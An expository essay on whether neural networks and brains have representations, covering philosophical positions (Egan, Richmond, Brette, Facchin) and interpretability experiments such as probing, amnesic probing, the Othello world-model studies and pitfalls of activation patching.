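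The gloss is useful because researchers wanted to explain seeing, which people ordinarily describe in terms of content. It also lets them classify the mechanism's runs as accurate or mistaken. Different purposes call for different glosses. For example, one state in a frog's brain correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things. A researcher might choose "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain how it survives, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism works. For Egan, there is no further fact about which of these the state really represents, so Fodor's disjunction problem needs no solution.

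Noam Chomsky goes further and says the notion of content has no place in theories of vision or language. Egan agrees that content is outside the theory proper, but thinks Chomsky's view leaves nothing to connect the theory with the abilities researchers wanted to explain.

*Decoding cognitive neuroscience* (2025) argues, against Egan, that content is part of the explanation in some areas of neuroscience. A reader of Egan's summary objected that calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" already interprets it, so there is no neutral theory underneath the gloss. Egan replied that researchers do use content to describe what they want to explain, but that their explanation need not use it.

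This reply works for Marr's filter, because mathematicians already understood the function it computes. It works less well for a middle layer of a language model. Researchers have the complete list of weights, which is exact but far too long to take in, and they may have a description such as "responds to text about coffee". Often they have nothing in between, so the description of content is the only compact theory available, and they must rely on it for the explanation that Egan expects from the mathematics.

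### What representational explanation is for

Rosa Cao also asks what scientists want from the concept. In her 2022 paper *Putting Representations to Use*, she says that neural representations should connect facts about the brain's wiring with the interpreted abilities that scientists set out to explain. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa quote this in *‘Neuronal representation’ is not a defective concept* and give the retina as their own example. Its neurons respond to pressure as well as light, which is why people see flashes when they press on their eyes. Scientists say that these neurons represent light because their response to light, not to pressure, helps explain vision.

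Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, asks what the concept of representation helps scientists do, and answers that it lets them use the structure of one thing as a model of another. Richmond thinks philosophers have been too quick to ask what representation is. They notice that scientists explain things by talking about representations, assume that these explanations work by attributing a special property to parts of the brain, and then try to define that property.

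Suppose a mouse runs 30 metres east and 40 metres north, then heads straight home. By geometry, its route back is 50 metres to the southwest. If the mouse reliably gets home from wherever it has wandered, the same geometry is a good model of its behaviour. A researcher can then model the steps inside the brain as a running total of distances and directions. By thinking of some neurons as representing direction, the researcher can identify which part of the geometry their activity should match. Richmond describes this approach as using the environment to model the brain.

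Researchers studied the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical relationships, in much the same way. They worked out what a pin that moves in a slot was doing by matching it to an irregularity in the moon's motion. Richmond says this explanation does not depend on whether the pin represents the moon in a philosopher's sense.

On this view, calling something a misrepresentation is a way of simplifying a model. Mineralogists describe ideal crystals and dismiss most flawed ones as imperfect. Face recognition researchers likewise set aside errors people make when tired or distracted. They keep an error in the model if it reveals something about the mechanism, as the tendency to see faces in electrical outlets does.

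Critics say that deflationism is unstable. If being a representation is trivial, deflationists are in effect eliminativists, and if it is not trivial, they are realists. Hutto and Myin argue for the first half of this dilemma in *Deflating deflationism about mental representation*. They say that if talk of representations is only convenient labelling, the main reason for positing representations has gone. Richmond avoids the dilemma by offering no account of what a representation is. Similarly, an ecologist can explain a decline in fish by a decline in trees, even if biologists are right that no single property makes something a tree or a fish.

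### Better and worse descriptions

If no fact about content underlies a description, something else must make it better or worse than the alternatives. Richmond says researchers should judge it by the model it gives them. A good model is accurate, fits what they know about the rest of the system, and doesn't require them to dismiss too many cases as errors.

For example, one researcher could model the hidden unit from the table of dog photographs as tracking dogs, and another could model it as tracking furry animals with four legs. The first model predicts a low value for the horse in fog and a high value for a hairless dog. The second predicts the reverse. The horse scored 3.2. If the hairless dog scores 0.6, the second model is better, and the researchers can establish this without asking what the unit really represents. The first researcher could reasonably call the horse an error if it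 were the only odd photograph. But if every horse, sheep and goat scores above 3, the "dog" model leaves out most of what the unit does.

Sometimes two descriptions of a unit make the same predictions about every input and intervention anyone can try. Egan and Richmond would then have researchers choose between them according to their purpose. A realist such as Shea could say that only one description identifies the correlation that explains how training shaped the unit. This disagreement matters only to someone who wants to know more than how the network behaves now.

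Deflationism removes one kind of reification, since someone who treats "dog" as a gloss won't look inside the network for a further ingredient that makes the unit about dogs. But most of the mistakes that worry interpretability researchers are about causes and parts. The latent labelled "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin", so anyone relying on the label would wrongly expect no response to that word, whether or not they considered the label a gloss.

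A pragmatic view of content also creates a problem for vehicles. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, combines such a view with realism about vehicles, and Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call the two "uneasy bedfellows". The combination is especially uneasy in interpretability, where researchers often use the content to find the vehicle. For example, the direction a probe finds depends on which photographs someone labelled "dog". If the label depends on the researcher's purposes, so does the choice of direction, and the researcher still needs evidence that the network treats that direction as a unit.

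### The steam-engine governor

Eliminativists often begin with capable systems that seem to have no representations. In the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots out of layers of simple controllers that connected sensors to motors. One layer kept the robot from bumping into things, and another made it wander. The robots had no central map of the room. If someone moved a chair, the sensors detected it in its new position and the robot steered around it. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that robots do better to use the world as its own model.

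In 1995, Tim van Gelder used the example of the governor that James Watt used on steam engines. Cotton mills needed engines that ran at a constant speed, but the speed changed with the steam pressure and the number of machines attached. A programmer today might solve the problem with a loop that measures the speed, compares it with the target, calculates a change to the steam valve, makes that change and repeats. Such a program contains a number that stands for the engine's speed.

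Watt's governor has a vertical spindle that the engine turns, with two weighted arms hinged to it. As the spindle turns faster, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage from the arms closes the valve. If θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω is the speed of the engine, then

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

Here n is the gearing between engine and spindle, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms, and r depends on the friction in the hinges. The first term is the outward effect of the spinning, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third is friction, which slows the arms whichever way they move. When the arms are swung out and steady, the first two terms are equal, so cos θ = g/(l n²ω²).

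If the arms are half a metre long and the engine and spindle both turn at 6 radians per second (just under one turn per second), then cos θ = 9.8/(0.5 × 36) = 0.54, and the arms hang at 57°.

1. Someone disconnects a loom. With less work to do, the engine speeds up to 7 radians per second, while the arms are still at 57°.
2. The outward term is now about 22.4 and gravity's is 16.4, so the arms accelerate outwards at about 6 radians per second squared. If the engine stayed at this speed, they would settle at 66°.
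3. The rising arms close the valve. Less steam reaches the engine, and it slows down.
4. As the speed falls, the outward term shrinks and gravity pulls the arms back. Friction stops them from swinging up and down indefinitely, and the engine settles close to its original speed.

Van Gelder argued that the governor never measures the speed and then calculates a response. The angle and the speed affect each other continuously, and he thought this relationship was too complex to say that one stands for the other. In step 1, for instance, the arms are at the angle that goes with a speed of 6, although the engine is running at 7. Van Gelder suggested that cognition might work more like this than like a computer program.

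Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that dynamical models still contain stand-ins for things outside the system. The angle of the governor's arms carries information about the speed, and the valve responds to that angle. One could say that the arms briefly misrepresent the speed in step 1. But Ramsey's firing pin would count as a representation by the same reasoning. Richmond observes that anyone can describe the governor this way, though people generally understand it without doing so. The equation already explains how the governor works, so talk of representation adds very little.

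Van Gelder's argument applies poorly to most current networks. An image classifier runs through its layers once, in order, so its processing divides into steps. A language model feeds each word it produces back into its next input, but this loop also runs in steps. Recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, are closer to the governor.

Brooks's robots could do without a map because they could always sense the room. The Othello network that Yetman discusses receives only a list of moves, so it cannot look up where the pieces are. But it has the whole list at every step, so it could work out what it needs each time without keeping track of the board. It may be hard to tell whether a robot or an animal keeps track of its surroundings or works out what it needs each time, but researchers can find out for a network by reading and changing its activations.

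### Minds without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) that the simplest kinds of cognition involve no content. Tree rings vary with a tree's age, but they aren't true or false about it. Hutto and Myin think the same holds for brain states that vary with the environment, even if evolution shaped them. Natural selection can favour a frog that snaps at flies, but in their view this doesn't give the frog's brain state the content that a fly is present. They think content appears only when creatures learn shared practices, such as language, in which signs can be used correctly or incorrectly.

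This argument clearly counts against calling a hidden unit in an image classifier a representation. Hutto and Myin think that correlation alone never amounts to a claim, so they would have no reason to change their minds because gradient descent shaped the unit instead of evolution, or because someone had read every weight.

It is harder to say whether language models have content. Their training text comes from the practices that Hutto and Myin think produce content, but a model could learn the patterns in that text without taking part in the practices. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) describes a language model's states as statistical encodings of its training text. For the states to count as more than that, the model should perform operations that follow the content when the content and the statistics conflict. Researchers can test for this, but a critic who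 accepts Hutto and Myin's argument would say that even a perfect score shows only that the model is more sophisticated.

### Codes without a reader

The neuroscientist Romain Brette objects to a narrower idea, that neurons encode things about the world and the brain decodes them. In *Neural coding*, Brette (2019) accepts that "this neuron encodes the stimulus" can be a literal report of a correlation in an experiment. The claim becomes a metaphor when someone adds that the brain reads the code. A decoder turns a signal back into the original message, but the brain doesn't turn its activity back into the angle of a bar on a screen. The experimenter does that, using a table of stimuli that isn't available to the animal.

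Correlation alone is weak evidence that a cell encodes something. The cells that make the heart beat fire at a rate that varies with how fast an animal is running, yet few people would say that they encode running speed. Brette also points out that a code needs a reader who understands it. If the reader is another part of the brain, researchers have to explain how that part understands the code, which raises the same problem again, without end.

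Brette accepts that representation may be needed to explain what people do, but he thinks it will turn out to consist of processes with certain properties, not coded messages passed from one neuron to the next. He also accepts the language of communication where there is a communication problem, as when signals from the whole visual field have to pass through the optic nerve.

Researchers who use probes can easily fall into the confusion that Brette describes. A researcher who trains a probe for part of speech has labels that the network never received, and the probe's success shows what the researcher can decode. In other respects, Brette's argument is weaker for networks than for brains. He objects that the coding metaphor treats an animal as a device that turns stimuli into responses, although an animal is always active and its own movements change what it senses. This objection doesn't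 apply to an image classifier, which does simply turn stimuli into responses.

Some networks also decode in the literal sense. A sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct the activations it started from, and the last layer of a language model turns activations into probabilities for words. The regress also ends here, because each layer only multiplies, adds and applies a fixed function, none of which requires understanding. But this literal sense of decoding doesn't justify the claim that a middle layer "reads" the noun or the dog.

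### Looking for maps in the brain

In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Marco Facchin challenges the kind of representation that even Ramsey accepts, the internal map or model. Facchin adopts four conditions from Paweł Gładziejewski. The vehicle's parts must match the target's parts one to one, and the relations among the vehicle's parts must match those among the target's. This similarity must guide action, so that a better match makes success more likely. It must be able to guide action when the target is not affecting the system, as a map of Tokyo can help someone plan a trip from Buenos Aires. And the system must be able to detect errors. Facchin looks for brain states that meet all four conditions and finds none.

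Single neurons fail because there is no principled way to divide one neuron's response into parts that match the parts of a face or a bar.

The brain's maps of the body look more promising, because neighbouring areas respond to neighbouring body parts. But Facchin argues that the layout doesn't guide action, because an animal would behave the same if its neurons were moved around but kept all their connections. In one experiment, researchers connected infrared sensors to the region of rats' brains that maps the body, in an order that matched the map for some rats and in a scrambled order for others. The rats with scrambled connections learned more slowly but eventually did just as well. Each neuron in these maps also responds to several things, so the neurons don't match their targets one to one.

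A third candidate is the whole space of activations that a group of neurons can produce. Similar faces may produce similar activations, so the space resembles the set of faces. Facchin replies that the neurons can be in only one of these states at a time, so the space is a scientist's summary of many moments and cannot be a working part of a brain. Shea and others define structural representations as collections of states, which would allow the space to count, but Facchin thinks a collection is too abstract to be part of a mechanism.

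The first two of these arguments apply easily to networks. If a programmer renumbers the units in an ordinary layer but keeps each unit's connections, the network will give the same outputs. Many units also respond to several unrelated things. Directions might match their targets better than single units do, but that needs separate evidence.

The argument about activation spaces does not apply to transformers. A transformer keeps a separate activation available for each word or fragment of its input, and its attention heads compare these activations. Suppose a text mentions Rome, Paris and Lyon, the distances between the three activations match the distances between the cities, and an attention head uses those distances to compute which two cities are closest. These activations would be parts of one vehicle, present at the same time, and their relations would guide the output. The cities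 are not affecting the model as it runs, so the third condition holds too. Researchers could test the second condition by moving the activation for Lyon and checking whether the answer changes as the map predicts. The fourth is more doubtful, since a model that answers once and gets no feedback cannot detect errors in its map.

### What researchers mean by the word

In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Luis Favela and Edouard Machery (2023) report a survey on how scientists apply the concept in practice. They recruited participants through online advertisements and 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and 736 people completed the survey. They excluded people who failed an attention check, lacked research training or gave the same answer throughout, and analysed the answers of the remaining neuroscientists, psychologists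 and philosophers.

Near the end of the survey, a very large majority in all three disciplines answered "yes" when asked whether cognition involves representations. The main part of the survey was four preregistered studies, which each participant took in random order. Each study described an experiment in which researchers recorded a brain's response to pictures, mostly of faces and houses. Participants rated six descriptions of that response from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"): that the brain activity represented the stimulus, carried information about it, was about it, responded to it, processed it or identified it.

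In three of the studies, Favela and Machery gave different participants different versions of the experiment. They counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.005.

| Study | What differed between versions | Variation in all ratings that this explained | Effect on "represents" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vehicle | A single neuron or a whole brain area | 0.1% or less (p = 0.06) | None found |
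| 2. Specificity | The area responded only to faces, or also to houses | 3% (p < 0.001) | Psychologists agreed more when it responded only to faces; no significant effect for neuroscientists (p = 0.059) |
| 3. Function | Only a correlation with faces, or also a role in a larger brain network | 0.2% (p = 0.009) | None found |
| 4. Misrepresentation | Nothing; an area for faces responded once to a house | Not applicable | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject "misrepresents" |

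The choice of description mattered much more, explaining between 19% and 23% of the variation in the first three studies. Neuroscientists and psychologists were willing to say that the brain responded to the stimulus, processed it or carried information about it. For "represents", "is about" and "identifies", their average answer in the first study was "neither agree nor disagree". Most of the answers were near the middle, so the average was not the result of strong agreement and strong disagreement cancelling out.

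Favela and Machery wrongly predicted that scientists would treat the six descriptions alike and would be willing to say that the brain had made a mistake. They were right that specificity would matter and that the type of vehicle would not. Differences between the disciplines were small, though philosophers were less reluctant than the others to call the response to the house an error.

The third and fourth studies pose the most difficulty for philosophers who say a representation must be used and must be capable of error, because the scientists' ratings gave no sign that they apply either test. But a single response to a house is weak evidence of error, and a careful participant might have attributed it to noise. Participants could also have reasonably given neutral answers about "represents" because a short description leaves out most of what a strict definition requires.

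Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation may be too imprecise to settle disputes about which brain activity represents what. They suggest that scientists should either reform it, by specifying what makes something a representation, or eliminate it, but don't say which. They say that eliminating it would have serious drawbacks, but that scientists already have causal, informational and dynamical ways of describing the brain.

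Richmond (2023), in a *Commentary* on the survey, accepts the findings but not the conclusion. The survey asked people to sort brain activity into representations and everything else, but concepts can be useful in science without sorting anything. Researchers model misinformation as if it were a spreading virus, and traffic as if it were a fluid. We would learn nothing about why fluid mechanics helps by asking them whether traffic is a fluid. Richmond would rather test what people can do with a representational description, such as whether it helps them predict a system better than a causal description does.

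That experiment would be easier to run in interpretability than in neuroscience. One group of researchers could receive a description of a latent's content and another a list of the units it affects. Both groups would predict how the model will behave on new text or after an intervention, and their predictions could be checked against what the model does. The survey provides no evidence about interpretability researchers, because Favela and Machery chose not to recruit computer scientists.

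Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa defend the ambiguity of "representation". Neuroscientists use the concept because they want to explain abilities such as memory and perception, but nobody yet knows whether the explanation will involve single neurons, networks or processes that unfold over time. A strict definition now would rule out candidates before anyone had tested them. They point out that the success of deep learning led many people to take non-symbolic representations seriously, which a definition in terms of symbols would have excluded. But they object to people who use the word only to make their work sound more impressive.

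A reader replied that if the goal is so unclear, scientists won't know when they have reached it, and that no number of correlations will reveal what a brain state means. The second objection assumes that meaning is something beyond the explanation, which Egan and Richmond deny. The first is harder to dismiss. Interpretability researchers, too, don't yet know whether neurons, directions or circuits will explain what a model can do, so there is a case for using "representation" loosely while they search. The case is weaker once they report a result, because they can then say whether they trained a probe, changed an activation or corrected an error.

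## Does the network use what can be decoded from it?

On the permissive view, a network represents tense if a probe can predict a sentence's tense from the network's activations. Harding's second criterion adds that the network must use the information for its task. This difference matters because experiments since 2020 show that networks don't use everything researchers can decode from them.

### Properties the network doesn't need

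In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They used only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks choose an answer. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences. No verb appeared in both the training and test sets for the probes, so the probes could not succeed by memorising verbs.

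On the simplest network, which adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence, the probe was right 82.2% of the time. It scored 82.4% on the same network trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. The researchers repeated the experiment with singular and plural subjects and objects, and with three other networks. All the probes scored between 72% and 83%, compared with 50% for chance, whether or not the property could have helped with the task.

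Much of this information came from word vectors that other researchers had already trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started one network with random word vectors instead, its score for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A network can therefore carry information because its parts already contained it. But the experiment shows only that training did not reward the network for using tense. To find out whether a network does use a property, researchers have to change its activations.

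In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used iterative null space projection to remove the directions in which linear probes could find a property from the last layer before BERT predicts a word. BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time before any removal, and they measured how often it did so afterward. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

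| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
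| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing information about parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. Removing information about phrase boundaries did no damage, although a probe could find the boundaries about 84% of the time. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much damage the removal did.

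The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30, and removing as many at random was almost as harmful. To check whether a removal had taken out more than the intended property, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its final step. This restored accuracy to 97% for the coarser parts of speech but only 74% for grammatical relations, which suggests that removing grammatical relations had destroyed other information too.

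In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at about 57%. Removing information about where phrases start lowered it by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5, slightly more than random removal did. For grammatical relations, accuracy was exactly the same, 4.67%, after the real and random removals. The last step makes little or no use of phrase boundaries, but earlier layers may already have used them, so these results don't show that BERT never uses them.

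### A network that plays Othello

The best-known evidence that a network uses a property researchers can decode comes from work on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

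Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of moves, with a different symbol for each of the 60 squares where a player can move. It received no board or rules, and the symbols didn't indicate which squares were neighbours. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

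The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of the squares, not much better than the 27% error on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% of the squares at the trained network's best layer, compared with 26% for similar probes on the random network.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe would decode a different board. Suppose it is Black's turn, and a row contains a black disc, then a white disc, then an empty square. Suppose also that playing on the empty square would trap no discs in other directions. The move is legal because it traps the white disc. If that disc were black, the move would be illegal. A network that uses the board information should therefore stop predicting the move when the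 researchers edit its activations to change the white disc to black.

Each edit adjusted an activation in small steps until the probe decoded the new colour from it. The researchers had to repeat the edit in several layers because later layers also used activations they had not edited. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour. For each edited board, they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves and counted each illegal move included or legal move missed as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 test cases, compared with 2.68 for its unedited predictions.

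They also tested 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, so the network could not have learned what to do on them by remembering games. The network averaged 0.06 errors on these boards with the edit and 2.59 without it.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network and found that linear probes had performed poorly because of the labels. Their linear probes never exceeded about 75% accuracy when classifying squares as black, white or empty, but reached 99.6% when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move.

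In a simplified version, one number in the activation is 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent.

| Player to move | Colour of the disc | Whose disc | Number in the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | mine | 1 |
| Black | white | yours | −1 |
| White | white | mine | 1 |
| White | black | yours | −1 |

The number gives the owner directly, but 1 means black on one turn and white on the next. A linear probe for colour would need a positive weight on Black's turns and a negative weight on White's, but it has only one weight. Adding a second number for whose turn it is doesn't help, because colour depends on the combination of the two. A probe with a hidden layer can compute that combination, which explains the earlier results. A linear probe can still recognise empty squares. Since about half the squares are empty over a whole game,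 a probe that recognised those and guessed the colours of the rest would score about 75%.

Nanda and colleagues also edited the board more simply, by adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. When they changed the owner of a disc, there were 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without an edit. When they erased a disc, the average was 0.02, compared with 2.73.

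These edits alone do not prove that the network uses ownership. On any single turn, changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing its owner, and the earlier edits based on colour worked almost as well. The stronger evidence is that one fixed direction works on both players' turns. Without relying on a probe, the researchers also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's.

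Ownership is a sensible variable for this task because the rules treat the two colours alike. But people looking at an Othello board see black and white, and Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Anyone who stopped after the first linear probes would have wrongly concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that probes for ownership reach 99.5% accuracy, and that they work even on a single-layer network.

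It isn't always obvious which variable is the natural one. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron could be described as a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. If the network then computes gravity, which depends on squared distance, the second description fits its calculation better.

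The board does not explain everything the network does, either. In the second half of a game, the legal moves often become decodable in an earlier layer than the complete board. With few empty squares left, the network may be able to predict legal moves without computing the complete board. Yet editing the board still worked in these positions, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may use both methods, or it may make a rough prediction and then refine it with the board.

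### Tests on other Othello networks

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. The researchers then looked for linear maps that would turn one model's activations into another's. After mapping, the average similarity was between 69% and 97%, depending on the pair of models and the method. They regard this as stronger evidence than probing provides that the models learn the layout of the board.

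Yuan and Søgaard's comparison of models is weaker evidence about whether the networks use what can be decoded from them, because they did not edit activations to see whether the predictions changed. The versions they compared were trained on only 20,000 games, and most still made illegal predictions on between a quarter and more than a third of the moves in the random games. The activations also came from each model's final layer, where models might resemble each other because they are about to predict similar moves.

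In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether networks trained on Othello rely on the board when they learn something new. They randomly labelled every possible board 0 or 1, then trained the networks further on a small sample of labelled games. Because the labels were random, no network could work out the right label for a new board. But a network that generalises by board should give the same label to two games that lead to the same board, and often different labels to games that lead to different boards.

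The researchers scored both tendencies on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their Othello-trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello did not make the network more likely to generalise by board.

The networks tended instead to group boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained one to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board that had the right legal moves. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly, but when they trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its predictions implied a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems.

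The Othello results and the interventions can both be right, because the experiments tested different things. Li's and Nanda's edits tested whether the board affects the next move while the network's weights stayed fixed. Vafa's test changed the weights and measured what the network generalises from. A network could use the board to choose moves and still learn a new task through some other property. The networks also differed. Vafa and colleagues describe their networks' predictions as legal about 90% of the time in one place and nearly 100% in another, so some may have learned the game less well than Li's.

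The edits can show that the network uses a square's state only when that state affects which moves are legal. If a disc's owner doesn't affect which moves are legal, a network that uses the board correctly and one that ignores that disc will respond to the edit the same way. Probes can decode such discs, but these experiments don't show that the network uses them.

*MetaOthello* (February 2026) reported that researchers still debated whether networks like these learn causal representations of a world or only surface statistics. It also reported growing agreement that a world model is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state of whatever produced the data. By that definition, the Othello network has a world model. The definition doesn't require the network to use the representation, though the interventions show that this one does. A definition requiring the network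 to apply the board to new tasks would be much harder to meet, and the networks Vafa's group trained would fail it. *MetaOthello* trains networks on several versions of the rules, so the same list of moves can lead to different boards.

### Maps and dates in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama 2 language models the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. They did the same with the names of 37,539 historical figures, predicting the year each one died. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. On names the probes had not seen, those trained on the largest model's activations reached 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death.

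Gurnee and Tegmark describe how such a score could mislead. Suppose a model only records which country each place is in. A probe can learn to predict a latitude of 46° north whenever the "France" direction is active and 36° north whenever the "Japan" direction is. Its predictions would make a good world map, but the probe would have learned the geography from its training labels.

They tested this by training the probe with one country left out at a time. The probe then tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but in the wrong absolute position. They measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than it put the place itself. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, where chance is 0.5. They call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features of its own, and note that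 a hierarchy of regions larger or smaller than countries could also explain the result.

Their causal evidence concerns individual neurons. In the smallest model, they found one neuron whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model sentences saying a famous work "was written in 19" and fixed the neuron at different values, which changed the decade the model predicted for all three works they tried. They also set four neurons to zero, one at a time. With one of the two place neurons off, the model did worst on words in descriptions of climates. With the other off, it often failed to predict "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". These results support the claim that the model uses some information about dates and places. They don't show that it uses the map, because the researchers did not move a place along the probe's latitude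 direction and check what else changed.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much of the map was available from word associations alone. Fixed word vectors, such as fastText's, are based on the words that appear near each word, and no network processes the names. Barenholtz trained the same kind of probe on averages of these vectors and on fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. The article vectors distinguish places or people with the same name.

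| Source of the vectors | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error for places (km) | R² for year of death | Median error for years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Fixed vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

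Fixed vectors for articles match Pythia's R² for places, though Pythia's typical error is half as large. Much of Llama's advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average location in each place's country would give an R² of 0.96 or better. Within countries, the predictions from every source were only weakly related to the true positions, though Llama's were best. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every probe did worse than guessing the average.

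*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) attributes this to how often place names occur together in text, which depends mainly on how far apart the places are. The paper proves that word vectors learned from such statistics have a spatial layout that linear probes can easily decode, and finds similar patterns in larger language models. We should therefore expect a good map from any system that records which words occur together.

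None of this shows that Llama doesn't use its map. A language model has later layers that might use the map, while a list of fixed vectors has none. Barenholtz excludes causal evidence from the comparison for this reason, and makes the same point about emotions. Averaged word vectors can identify which of twelve emotions a character feels in stories that never name it. But in a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues also reported that emotion directions change the model's behaviour, which the word vectors cannot explain.

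### Unnatural activations

An intervention can create an activation that the network would never produce on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this problem in activation patching, which replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another input. According to *reward-lens* (2026), that paper found that some large patching effects are spurious because they come from pathways the network never uses on ordinary inputs.

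Patching can produce a rare combination of activations even when each value is common on its own. Suppose two units each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. One input gives (1, 1) and another gives (−1, −1). If a researcher runs the first input but replaces the second unit's value with its value from the other input, the result is (1, −1), a pair that almost never occurs without patching.

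*reward-lens* measures how unusual an activation a is by its distance from the mean μ, adjusted for the way the units normally vary together, which the matrix Σ describes:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

For (1, 1) the distance is about 1.0, and for (1, −1) it is about 4.5. The software flags distances above 2. It labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference, and pernicious otherwise. The threshold has to account for the size of the layer, because under this formula an ordinary activation in a layer with 4,000 units would be about 63 from the mean.

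The label "pernicious" can only express a suspicion, because an intervention on something the network uses should also have a large effect. The impossible Othello boards probably required unusual activations, yet the network's predictions followed the rules on almost all of them. Unusual activations are a reason to look for other explanations of a result, but a detailed result can rule many of them out.

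### Dormant pathways

Researchers often patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes how this can change the output as expected even if the network doesn't normally use that direction.

Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first is 1 for photographs of dogs and 0 for others, but no later unit uses it. The second is always 0 on real photographs, but raising it would make later units push the output towards "dog". The network recognises dogs through another part of the layer.

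1. A dog photograph gives (1, 0) and a cat photograph gives (0, 0).
2. A researcher patches the direction that weights both numbers equally. The dog's activation has a component of (0.5, 0.5) in this direction, and the cat's has none.
3. After the patch, the cat's activation is (0.5, 0.5).
4. The second number is now 0.5, so later units push the output towards "dog".

The researcher would conclude that the network uses this direction to recognise dogs. But patching either number alone would do nothing, because nothing in the network uses the first and the second is 0 in both photographs. The combined direction works because the first number provides information about dogs and the second a dormant pathway to the output.

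Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can include intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. They still credit the examples with advancing the field.

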